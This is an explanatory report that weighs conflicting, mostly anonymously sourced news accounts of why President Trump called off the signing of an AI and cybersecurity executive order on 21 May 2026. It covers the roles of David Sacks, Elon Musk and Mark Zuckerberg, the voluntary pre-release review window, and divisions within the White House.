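# The reported Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks calls and Trump's unsigned AI order of May 2026

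## The order, the three men and the days before the signing

President Donald Trump was due to sign an executive order on artificial intelligence and cybersecurity in the Oval Office on the afternoon of Thursday 21 May 2026. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some guests were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he had postponed the signing because he "didn't like certain aspects" of the text. News reports soon attributed the reversal to his conversations with three men from the technology industry: David Sacks, an investor who had been his AI adviser until March, Elon Musk, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Musk and Meta replied that their conversations with Trump took place only after he had made his decision. Within three days, The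 Jakarta Post published an article on the dispute, *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026). Trump signed a revised version of the unsigned text (the May order) on 2 June (the June order).

### Why the White House drafted an order

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal departments and agencies. Congress does not vote on it, so the president relies on powers he already has. The June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, cites the Constitution and the laws of the United States as the source of those powers. A president needs a statute to impose a duty on a private firm, so an order binds officials much more readily than it binds companies. An order is also easy to undo. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump rescinded President Biden's order on AI, which had asked developers to evaluate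 the safety of their models and to report on those with possible military uses. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) mentions the rescission alongside a speech Vice President JD Vance gave in Paris a few weeks later, in which he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future.

A White House plan to look at new AI models before their release was a change of course, caused mainly by a single product. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Anthropic had spent a few weeks using Mythos to look for zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's own developers do not know about. It found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in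 OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to get from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, but the maintainers of OpenBSD and Linux have patched the flaws, which is reasonable evidence that they were real. Anthropic limited access to Mythos to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable tool. Axios reported that by early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities.

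In April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street firms to an urgent meeting at the Treasury to warn them about Mythos, according to Binkley and O'Brien's *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). On 17 April Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The White House said afterwards that the two sides had discussed "shared approaches and protocols" for handling the technology. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after Amodei insisted on keeping its models out of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company was fighting the designation in court, though Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official as saying that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models.

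The evidence of pressing for a response is stronger for Bessent than for Wiles. Frazier and Rozenshtein place him in the faction that wanted the May order signed, and Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that he led much of the administration's reaction to Mythos. The evidence for Wiles is that she took charge of the Anthropic problem herself and opened the talks.

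A related plan was in the works before Mythos appeared, according to one person who spoke to Axios for *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Under that plan, the Pentagon would lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments use. Mythos made such ideas more urgent and broadened their scope. In the last week of April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans, and on 4 May *The New York Times* made the plans public. The options then still included a formal government review of every new model, but some officials wanted the government to have only first access, with no power to block a release.

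### The May order and the tests that already existed

The draft order adopted the milder option. It leaked, and Gizmodo printed it in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Most of the text dealt with the government's own defences: binding security directives for civilian networks, more hiring of cybersecurity staff, and a clearinghouse under the Treasury through which officials and companies would find and patch software flaws together. A shorter part created a voluntary scheme in which a developer could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 90 days before public release (the review window), so that agencies could test the model and prepare for its capabilities. Under another clause, the scheme could not be read as a mandatory licence.

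Companies were already giving unreleased models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers, which no law requires them to sign. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and the office later renegotiated the terms to suit the Trump administration. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's company xAI followed on 5 May 2026, sixteen days before the cancelled ceremony.

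Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards weakened or removed, so that evaluators can measure capabilities that the model's refusals would otherwise hide. Specialists from other agencies may take part. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May, some of them on unreleased models.

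CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, but Kahn points out that its own experts may lack access to classified information or the advanced hacking skills found elsewhere in the national security establishment. That helps to explain why the drafters of the May order wanted the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, to lead a classified process for deciding which models were powerful enough to be covered. Frazier and Rozenshtein think the order would have extended the CAISI arrangement, largely by adding a layer of coordination. If they are right, Trump declined to sign a more organised version of what the leading companies were mostly doing already.

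(CAISI has since changed its name. Its page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, in keeping with an order of 29 September 2026 by which Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* explains.)

### Accelerationists and doomers

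Coverage of the May order often refers to "accelerationists", who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible with few rules, and "doomers", a dismissive word for people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Accelerationists argue, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*, that regulation could hobble the United States in its race with China, whose developers are close behind. Advocates of AI safety want rules to keep AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity, and some also fear for the economy if AI makes human labour unnecessary.

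Accelerationists feared that the May order would lead to de facto licensing, in which companies need government approval to release a model even though no law requires it. Something close to that already existed for one model, Anthropic's Mythos. Kahn cites press reports that the White House had stopped Anthropic from letting more companies use it, on national security grounds.

The label "doomer" fits the May order less well. An unnamed source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Although some of its supporters did fear catastrophe, the text was mostly about hackers and unpatched software, and the official most closely tied to it was the Treasury Secretary, who was worried about banks.

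### Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg in May 2026

Sacks, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist, had been the White House "AI and crypto czar". He served as a special government employee, which limited him to 130 days of work. He spread those days out but had used them up by late March 2026, as Mitchell reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (2026). Sacks announced his departure on television on 26 March, according to Reuters.

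He remained an adviser to Trump. One day earlier, Trump had appointed the first members of his President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) lists Sacks as co-chair alongside Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. PCAST has no power to carry out its recommendations. When Trump set up the council, he assigned one of its two co-chair seats to the czar, as White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) shows, and Sacks kept that seat after leaving the czar's job.

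In May, Sacks had a title and influence with the president but no formal authority over the order. Officials still treated him as someone to consult. Kratsios, Staff Secretary Will Scharf and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were among those who briefed him on the draft in the week of the planned signing, according to *Silicon override* (2026), a reprint of *The Washington Post*'s report.

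Kahn calls Sacks a prominent accelerationist, who believes that any federal regulation will hurt American innovation and American technology companies and that falling behind China could be disastrous. Sacks also invests in technology companies for a living and is an important political donor. His convictions and his interests both favor the same position, so it is hard to tell from that position alone which motivated him.

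Musk held no government post. He runs Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, and had led the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, earlier in Trump's term before leaving the White House. He was not among the thirteen members Trump named to PCAST in March besides the co-chairs, an absence Goldman remarked on in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (2026). The council can have up to 24 members, and Trump promised to name more. Musk still had standing with Trump, and *Silicon override* counts him, with Sacks and the big AI companies, among the donors who could be central to Republican fundraising in the years ahead.

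Musk's commercial interest in the May order came through xAI, which builds frontier models and would have had to decide whether to submit them. But xAI had just signed up for CAISI's tests, so the company had no objection in principle to the government examining a model before its public release, whatever Musk thought of a review window of up to 90 days.

Zuckerberg was an ordinary member of PCAST. He criticised Trump during Trump's first term but became a vocal supporter in the year before the May order. Meta was also developing advanced models, and it appears in neither the 2024 nor the 2026 round of CAISI agreements, so the voluntary scheme may have meant a bigger change for Meta than for xAI.

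Frazier and Rozenshtein note that a company that took part would ship its model later than a rival that stayed out. That delay is a real disadvantage in a market where developers release new models every few weeks. But Meta and xAI had no more to lose from it than Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both indicated support for the scheme, according to Kahn. A commercial stake gives Musk and Zuckerberg a possible motive for opposing the order, but it is weak evidence that they did oppose it and no evidence of when either of them spoke to Trump.

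### Tuesday and Wednesday

By the week of the planned signing, the White House was presenting the order as finished. On Tuesday 19 May the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI, a smaller developer, according to an account from the news site The Information cited in Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). Industry officials also received a written summary that day, according to *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026). OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had told reporters a week earlier that the company believed in working with the government on safety. Vance, taking questions at the White House on Tuesday, would not discuss the text but said of new models that "we're trying to balance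 that safety against innovation", a softer line than he had taken in Paris.

Trump was also under pressure from his own supporters. His former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had written to him that week to ask for compulsory government tests of powerful models.

On Wednesday Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw of Reuters reported that Trump was expected to sign as soon as the next day and that his staff were trying to get the chief executives of AI companies to the ceremony. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the Oval Office for Thursday afternoon, which was short notice for people who run companies on the other side of the country. Frazier and Rozenshtein's list of invited companies does not include xAI. When Bloomberg Government published *Trump Set to Sign AI Cybersecurity Directive as Soon as Thursday*, the invitations had been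 sent but it was unclear who would come.

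## What unnamed sources said about the calls

Trump called off the ceremony on the morning of Thursday 21 May. By the end of the week Politico, *The Washington Post*, Axios and Semafor had each published an explanation of why, and Tripp Mickle of *The New York Times* offered a fifth on 4 June. All five accounts mention Sacks, but only some mention Musk and Zuckerberg. Those accounts differ on when the two men spoke to Trump, and Musk and Meta dispute the reported timing of those conversations.

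Nearly all of this comes from unnamed sources. The reporter usually knows who such a source is and how they got the information, but the reader sees only a label. "Senior White House official" at least indicates a position, while a "person familiar with the matter" could be someone who sat beside Trump during a call or a lobbyist who heard about it an hour later.

| Account | People behind it | Who spoke to Trump | Who rang whom | When | Effect |
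|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues (Politico, 21 May) | A senior White House official and two people familiar with the matter | Sacks | Sacks rang Trump | Thursday morning, but also "in the days before" | Sacks "derailed" the signing, though he was not the sole obstacle |
| *Silicon override* (*The Washington Post*, 21 May) | Three people familiar with the matter, one of them for the sequence of events | Sacks, Musk, Zuckerberg and other industry leaders | Unclear | Sacks and unnamed others before the postponement, Musk and Zuckerberg on Thursday afternoon | The calls "helped persuade" Trump not to sign, and the shelving followed the afternoon calls |
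| Axios (21 May) | Several "sources familiar", one of them for Trump's motive | Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg | Unclear | Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning | The main cause was that Trump "just hates regulation" |
| Semafor (same week) | "People familiar with the matter", no number | Unclear: the three men persuaded "the White House" | No mention of phone calls | No time | The three men and others got the order called off |
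| Mickle (*The New York Times*, 4 June) | Mickle, under his own name | Zuckerberg, Marc Andreessen and Sacks | Trump rang them | — | — |

### Sacks's briefing and change of mind

The call between Trump and Sacks has the best evidence. Cai and colleagues published their story shortly after nine on Thursday evening, and all three of their main sources linked the postponement to objections that Sacks had put to Trump. Their sequence of events came from the senior White House official, who said that Sacks had taken part in a review of the May order that week and that White House officials believed he was generally happy with it and would support it. According to the official, Sacks began to raise concerns on Wednesday night, including a fear that the voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory, and on Thursday morning he rang Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed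 it".

The Post's version is similar, but Sacks sounds less enthusiastic beforehand. According to *Silicon override*, he told the drafters after they briefed him that he could live with the order, but he pushed for a shorter review window. The drafters had heard the same complaint from industry officials, who wanted the window cut from 90 days to 14, three people told Cai and colleagues. So Sacks may have changed his mind less than the White House official suggested. He had already told the drafters that he wanted a shorter window, the draft kept the 90 days, and he took the matter to Trump.

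An unnamed source told Axios that Sacks "hated" the order, the strongest description of his view in any of the accounts. This may still be consistent with the Post's account, because people in government often tell colleagues they can live with a document they dislike, particularly when they expect to lose the argument. But if the Axios source was right, either the drafters badly misread Sacks or he let them think he could accept the order.

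Even on the most charitable reading, Sacks went over the heads of the officials who had consulted him without warning them. Cai and colleagues reported that his objections blindsided some White House staff, and the Post reported that many administration officials were surprised. A day later, Burns, Miller and Haslett wrote in *Trump had 'many' concerns about AI draft policy order* that senior officials were among those surprised. This part of the story is well supported because officials can report their own surprise at first hand, and reporters at two news organisations heard about it.

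Citing all three main sources, Politico reports that Sacks raised objections directly with Trump "in the days before" the planned release, as well as in the Thursday call. In the senior official's account, the doubts began only on Wednesday night, which leaves no time for days of complaints. The phrase may just be a loose description of Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But if Sacks had been talking to Trump about the order since early in the week, the Thursday call was the last of several, and Trump had already had time to form his own view.

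One of the sources also told Politico that Sacks was not the only obstacle, and cited opposition from some other industry leaders. Four people said that industry officials had raised concerns about the review process before the reversal. Musk and Zuckerberg could have been among the opponents, but the version of the story that Politico updated at 9.37 that evening names neither man, and nobody in it describes either of them speaking to Trump.

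### Musk and Zuckerberg, before the decision or after it

The Post's story is the main reason so many people believe Musk and Zuckerberg stopped the signing. The Post reported in its first sentence that "eleventh-hour phone calls" with industry leaders and Sacks helped persuade Trump not to sign. In the next paragraph, it named Musk and Zuckerberg among the leaders who spoke with him and, citing three people, reported that they warned him about the order's effect on AI development. A reader who stopped there would conclude that the two men called Trump before he made his decision and changed his mind. Lapshin summarised the story that way the next day in *Billionaires including Musk and Zuckerberg convinced Trump to delay AI executive order*, writing that Trump changed his mind after a series of phone calls with Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks.

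*Silicon override* gives a different sequence several paragraphs later. One of the people familiar with the events said that Trump decided to postpone the signing after conversations with Sacks and "other industry leaders". According to this person, the calls with Musk, Zuckerberg and other executives came later, in the afternoon, and only after them did Trump tell his staff that the order could not go ahead. Musk called the Post's report false, but the timing in this passage, the most detailed in the report, matches his account and Meta's. The passage still conflicts with the spirit of their statements, because it describes Musk and Zuckerberg arguing against the order on the day that Trump gave up on it.

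The Post revised the story after publishing it. The reprint includes a reply that Musk posted "after publication of this article". The passage about Sacks's briefing seems to have been in the original version, because Raw Story's *Trump's abrupt reversal on popular AI policy caught insiders off guard* (2026) quotes it word for word and includes no denials.

The sentence about Thursday afternoon is harder to date. If the Post's reporters had it from the start, it independently supports what Musk and Meta said. If they went back to their source after the denials and then added it, the source may have adjusted the story to fit them. Raw Story does not mention the afternoon calls. Neither does Lapshin, who put every call before the decision despite having seen Musk's reply. These omissions are only weak evidence of a late addition, since quick summaries of long articles often leave out this kind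 of detail.

Axios contradicts the Post on the timing, reporting that Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. That single sentence, which cites no source, is the best evidence against Musk and Meta. Axios also reports that Trump, Sacks and "some in industry" discussed the order before the signing was due, but it does not report what Musk or Zuckerberg told Trump, or confirm that either brought up the order. Meta and xAI had not replied to Axios's questions when the article came out, so their account of the timing could not have influenced it.

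The two accounts could both be accurate if each man spoke to Trump twice, once around the morning and once in the afternoon, but Musk's statement that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign" would then be false. Trump told reporters on Thursday morning that he had postponed the signing, so he must have decided somewhat earlier. The calls could also have taken place late that morning, which would fit both Axios's period and the claim by Musk and Meta that they came after the decision. In that case, the Post's source was wrong only about the hour.

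Otherwise, one of the news organisations made a mistake. Axios's sentence seems more likely to be wrong, because it covers three men in one stretch of time, and somebody who knew when Sacks had spoken to Trump could easily have assumed the others spoke to him in the same period. The Post's source separated them, but this was one person, and an outsider can't judge how that person knew.

Semafor's sources claimed that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks were among industry figures who persuaded the White House to call the order off, and that the push worked because Musk and others appealed to sympathetic officials there. This doesn't help much with the timing, because Musk could have lobbied White House staff for days and spoken to Trump only after the decision. Semafor's account would then fit his statement about the timing, but it would be much harder to reconcile with his claim that he still did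 not know what was in the order.

Later reports tend to mention Sacks but not Musk or Zuckerberg. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, which drew on people familiar with the discussions, reports that Trump scrapped the May order after warnings from AI companies and Sacks. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) says the cancellation came after Sacks's "involvement" and adds that Trump himself was not keen on the text. Little can be inferred from the missing names, because both stories were about the June order, which Sacks helped to negotiate. The reporters therefore had a reason to write about him that did not apply to the other two.

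### Postponement and shelving

If the Post's source is right, Trump made two decisions that Thursday, which most of the coverage treats as one. In the morning he told reporters that he had postponed the signing, and the White House emailed its guests an apology and a promise of "further details about a future date". That promise suggests the White House had not yet abandoned the order, though it may have been only a courtesy. Trump shelved the order after the afternoon calls, when he told his staff that it could not move forward.

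Trump had already announced the postponement before any calls on Thursday afternoon, so those calls cannot have caused it. They could have caused the shelving of the order, or made that decision firmer. Musk and Meta say their conversations took place after Trump had refused to sign. Their denials address only the postponement, and could be true even if the conversations contributed to the shelving.

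The evidence that Trump shelved the order is thin. It comes from one person, and a federal official told the Post for the same story that the order was not dead and that the administration would probably return to it. Both accounts can be true if Trump rejected the text but not the idea, and some later reporting suggests that he did. WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*, from early June, quotes a senior administration official as saying "We're back to the drawing board" and reports that some AI executives were unsure whether Trump would sign anything. The official's remark suggests that the order itself needed more work, not just a new signing date.

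Whatever Trump told his staff on 21 May, he approved a revised order eleven days later, on the night of Monday 1 June. According to WIRED, the administration had made few substantive changes apart from shortening the review window. WIRED's stories use "shelved", "scrapped", "nixed" and "canceled" almost interchangeably for the events of 21 May, so the word "shelved" in a news report is not evidence that the reporter had confirmed the afternoon instruction.

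### Who rang whom

A White House official told Politico that Sacks called Trump. It is unclear from the original reports whether Musk and Zuckerberg called Trump or he called them. The Post wrote that Trump "had phone calls with executives", and Axios wrote that the three men "spoke with" him.

Headlines and retellings introduced the idea that Musk and Zuckerberg placed the calls. The subheading above *Silicon override* refers to "last-minute calls from" Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, although the article never specifies that Musk or Zuckerberg placed a call. The Jakarta Post used almost the same words when it summarised the Post's report. Kahn, in Fortune, wrote of calls "to Trump from" Musk and Zuckerberg and described them as part of a lobbying campaign that Sacks led. The small change from "with" to "from" implies that the men contacted Trump to intervene.

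Mickle reversed the direction of the calls, reporting that Trump phoned Zuckerberg, Andreessen and Sacks. He did not list Musk. Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in technology companies. He does not appear in the four accounts from May, though he would fit among the "other industry leaders" whom the Post did not name.

If Mickle is right, Trump was already uneasy about the order and went looking for opinions. He could have guessed what Sacks and Andreessen would say about a new review of AI models, so his choice to call them would reveal something about what he wanted. They would still have influenced him, but by answering his question rather than by mounting a campaign, even if the advice was the same.

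Mickle and Politico's official contradict each other about who placed the call between Trump and Sacks, unless the two men spoke more than once. The official said nobody knew of the call while it was happening, so the official must have learned of it afterwards, from Trump, Sacks or someone they had told. Who placed a call is an easy detail to get wrong when people pass a story along. Mickle had two more weeks to check it, but his sources also had two weeks to read the other versions and consider which they preferred.

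### From Wednesday to Thursday evening

Put in order, the reported events look like this.

| Time | Reported event | Agreement and conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 20 May | The White House invites the leaders of five AI companies to a signing the next afternoon | No dispute. Frazier and Rozenshtein give the day and the companies |
| Wednesday night | Officials are still arguing over how onerous the scheme would be, and Sacks begins to raise concerns | A federal official described the argument to the Post, and a White House official described Sacks's doubts to Politico. The two fit together |
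| Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning | Musk and Zuckerberg speak with Trump | Axios only. Conflicts with the Post and with both denials, unless they spoke after Trump had decided |
| Thursday 21 May, morning | Sacks and Trump speak by phone | Politico has Sacks ringing. The Post and Axios also put a conversation with Sacks before the postponement. Mickle has Trump ringing |
| Thursday, about three hours before the ceremony | Trump announces the postponement and the White House emails the guests | No dispute |
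| Thursday afternoon | Musk and Zuckerberg speak with Trump by phone | One person in the Post. Fits both denials, conflicts with Axios |
| Thursday, after those calls | Trump tells his staff that the order cannot go forward | One person in the Post. A federal official in the same story calls the order "not dead" |

The accounts agree most closely about Wednesday night. Two officials, described differently and speaking to different newspapers, both said the order was still in trouble after the invitations had gone out. So Trump's staff had invited the heads of the largest AI companies to watch him sign an order that his own administration was still arguing about, and it was already in doubt before anyone spoke to him the next morning.

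If Sacks spoke to Trump after breakfast and the White House called off an afternoon ceremony about three hours ahead, the drafters had very little time to answer him, and by the official's account they did not know there was anything to answer. The Post reports that officials involved in drafting the order had rebuttals to several of Sacks's points, but it does not say when they gave them. They could have given them to Sacks on Wednesday night, to Trump after he had decided, or only to the reporters. If Trump heard Sacks's case without the rebuttals, a single call could have swayed him more than a meeting with both sides present would have.

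### What the sources could know, and what they stood to gain

Only two people hear a phone call unless someone else is in the room or on the line. An official can report first-hand that the drafters briefed Sacks, that he told them he could live with the order, that the email went out to the guests, and that Trump later gave his staff an instruction. But most officials would have to rely on Trump or the caller for what Sacks or Zuckerberg told the president. The same problem affects the claim that even Sacks's own staff did not know about his call, because a White House official could vouch that White House colleagues did not know but would have had to ask Sacks's staff whether they did.

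Only Trump knows directly how much the calls mattered to him, and the original reports differ in what they claim. Politico's opening sentence places the postponement "after" Sacks voiced concerns, which gives the order of events but not the cause. The Post reported that the calls "helped persuade" Trump, which makes them one cause among several. Semafor's sources said the industry figures persuaded the White House outright, while Politico's official said Sacks derailed the signing alone. The weaker claims are easier to support, because an official who learns that Sacks called at nine and that the ceremony was off by noon can only infer that the call was the reason, though that inference may well be right.

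The sources also had reasons to prefer some versions to others. Officials who had worked on the order for weeks and invited many people from Silicon Valley to the signing had to explain on Thursday evening why it hadn't been signed. The account in which Sacks approved the text and then went behind their backs put the blame on him. It was also useful in the staff dispute that followed. *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (TechCentral.ie, 2026), which summarised a follow-up by Politico, reported that by late May two senior White House officials were describing a split among the president's staff, and again saying that Sacks's phone call had sunk the order. WIRED placed Sacks on one side of the dispute and Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross on the other.

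The official had an interest in telling this story, but it may still be true. The official gave Politico details that Sacks could have contradicted, including the day he changed his position, and Politico asked Sacks for comment and got no reply. The Post's report that he "could live with" the order probably also came from someone close to the drafting, but it includes his request for a shorter window, which makes him look more reasonable. A source who only wanted to damage him would have left that out.

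Trump's own reluctance is among the better-supported claims in the unnamed reporting, because people who wanted opposite outcomes described it. The person who told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" evidently opposed the order, since he or she also called the whole exercise unnecessary. Opponents had good reason to describe the reversal as the president acting on his own convictions, because then nobody had to answer for having lobbied him, and supporters would have to change Trump's mind as well as get around Sacks. But some days later, aides trying to revive the order told WIRED much the same thing, that Trump was perhaps the biggest obstacle. One administration official thought that an end to the infighting would matter only "if it gets Trump to yes". Self-interest is a poor explanation for the aides' account, since their task would have been easier if Sacks, a former adviser, had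 been the only problem.

It is harder to guess who gained from putting Musk and Zuckerberg in the story. Supporters of the order might have wanted the public to think that billionaires had killed it. People who work for or with powerful men sometimes like to advertise those men's influence. Semafor describes its sources only as "people familiar with the matter", so a reader cannot tell whether they were officials, lobbyists or employees of a rival company. The same is true of the three people behind the Post's account of the warnings. Without at least a source's job description, a reader can judge a claim by little more than how specific it is and whether it fits with other claims.

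### Copies of the same report

By the weekend, a dozen articles said that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had talked Trump out of the order, but most had no sources of their own. Websites that summarised the Post added no evidence beyond its three sources. Fortune was open about relying on other reporting and credited "press accounts" for Sacks's call. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who were writing a legal and political analysis rather than investigating the calls, used Politico's quotation about Sacks and Axios's quotation about doomers. Their article is valuable on what the order would have done, but it adds no witness to Thursday's events.

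Summaries can also make news reports seem to agree when the originals don't. SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) cites Politico for opposition from a group that "reportedly included" Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks. The updated text of Politico's story names only Sacks, and Politico's follow-up a week later, as TechCentral.ie summarised it, again attributed the phone call that stopped the order to him. SiliconANGLE lists the same three names in the same order as Semafor and also describes Sacks as a venture capitalist, so the writer may have credited the wrong outlet. The Jakarta Post distinguished the two accounts, describing the Post's, which included Musk and Zuckerberg, as broader than Politico's.

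The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* combined Axios's timing, Wednesday evening to Thursday morning, with the warnings reported by the Post, and credited those warnings to both the Post and Politico. It confidently described all three men calling before the postponement to argue against the review scheme, an account that none of the three news organisations had published. It also attributed the remark about doomers to "a government official", although Axios had described the speaker, a critic of the order, only as a source familiar with the matter.

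Even the original accounts may share sources. Politico cited a "senior White House official" and the Post a "senior administration official", and both officials described Sacks warning Trump that reviews would slow innovation and make the United States lose its race with China. They could easily be the same person, because officials who want a story told often talk to more than one newspaper. The two senior officials in Politico's later story might include the one who spoke to it on 21 May. If so, the later story is evidence that this official's account had not changed, which is useful but worth less than an account from a new source.

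Mickle lists Andreessen but not Musk, and says Trump placed the calls, so he cannot have been repeating any of the versions from May. He may be wrong on either point. But he also says Zuckerberg spoke with Trump by phone, and his account is closer to independent confirmation of that call than any of the summaries are.

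## White House divisions and absent executives as causes

Semafor's sources said the industry's push against the order worked because Musk and others could appeal to accelerationists inside the White House, including officials at the National Economic Council and staffers in Vice President JD Vance's office. The other accounts of the cancelled signing don't include this explanation. If it is correct, some of Trump's staff helped stop an order that others had spent weeks writing.

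### Allies at the economic council and in Vance's office

The National Economic Council coordinates economic policy by gathering the views of departments such as Treasury and Commerce, trying to settle their disagreements and passing advice to the president. The vice president's office is Vance's staff of policy and political advisers. Neither body can block an executive order, but both can influence one because their staff attend the meetings where officials discuss the draft and their bosses can speak to the president in person.

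Some evidence from the following month makes the claim about the council more believable. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) names Ryan Baasch, a council official, as the person reportedly continuing the work of Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another adviser from Silicon Valley who was about to leave, inside the White House. Baasch had worked with both men to promote a federal law that would override state AI laws. So Sacks had a like-minded colleague at the council, but Axios does not report that Baasch opposed the May order, and his connection is to Sacks, not to Musk or Zuckerberg.

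*The Washington Post*'s first story on the postponement, which ran in *The Philadelphia Inquirer* as *Trump delays executive order on AI oversight hours before planned signing* (2026), also hints at divisions within the White House. Two people briefed on the plans said that some White House officials, as well as companies, had resisted a timeline that could slow the release of new models. They did not say where those officials worked.

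The evidence for Vance's office is weaker. Kahn mentions efforts to convince members of Vance's staff to raise concerns about the order with Trump, but he introduces this with "reportedly" and gives no source, so he may have been repeating Semafor. He also claims less than Semafor, since efforts to convince people can fail.

Vance's earlier views would have made his office a sensible place for opponents of the order to seek support. In his February 2025 Paris speech, he suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the May order would not have reassured anyone on his staff who still believed that.

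By May, though, Vance himself sounded more like a supporter. NBC News' *Trump scraps signing of landmark executive order regulating AI* (2026) quotes him as warning that week that a "bad actor could use Mythos" to exploit security flaws, and saying that the administration was working with technology companies to keep people safe. Semafor's claim is about his staffers, who may have disagreed with him or accepted the order's aim but disliked its text.

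No account describes a conversation about the order between Trump and anyone from these two offices, so it is hard to say how sympathy among the staff led to the president's decision. The claim also seems to conflict with what a White House official told Politico, that Sacks called Trump without anybody knowing. If officials at the council were working with the industry to stop the order, at least a few people in the White House knew it might be stopped. Both accounts can be right if the official was speaking only for the people who had drafted the order.

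### Hassett and the FDA

The council's director, Kevin Hassett, had recently made the plan sound much stricter than it turned out to be. In a television interview on 6 May, he said the White House was studying a possible order under which companies would release new models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until it has run trials, which usually take years, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the drug. A similar system for AI would have required companies to get a licence before releasing a model.

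The early plans had become public only two days earlier, so developers could not tell whether Hassett had made a loose comparison or accidentally revealed a decision.

Wiles replied that evening from a new account on X, promising that the White House would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy". She wrote that Trump and his administration were "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). Kahn describes this as a rebuke to Hassett. It probably was, but the long extracts in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (Mitchell, 2026) never mention him, and Mitchell places the post after remarks by both Hassett and Bessent, who had also been stressing safety.

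That Thursday, a senior White House official said Hassett's remarks had been "taken out of context a little bit" and that the White House wanted partnership with companies, according to *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026). Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports that Sacks also played down the comparison. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

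Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, describes nearly a day of anxiety in the industry before Wiles stepped in. Even after she did, several lobbyists still did not know where the White House stood, and one of them complained that the administration was not getting the right people into the room.

Hassett most likely contributed to the events of 21 May by adding to the grounds for Sacks's fear that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. In his interview, Hassett, a senior official, had described a compulsory scheme with apparent approval. The draft had a clause ruling out a mandatory licence, but a nervous company might reasonably have wondered how long the clause would last. The interview may also have affected the draft itself. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, writes that the drafters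 had rewritten the draft to forbid mandatory licensing, though he does not say that they did so because of Hassett.

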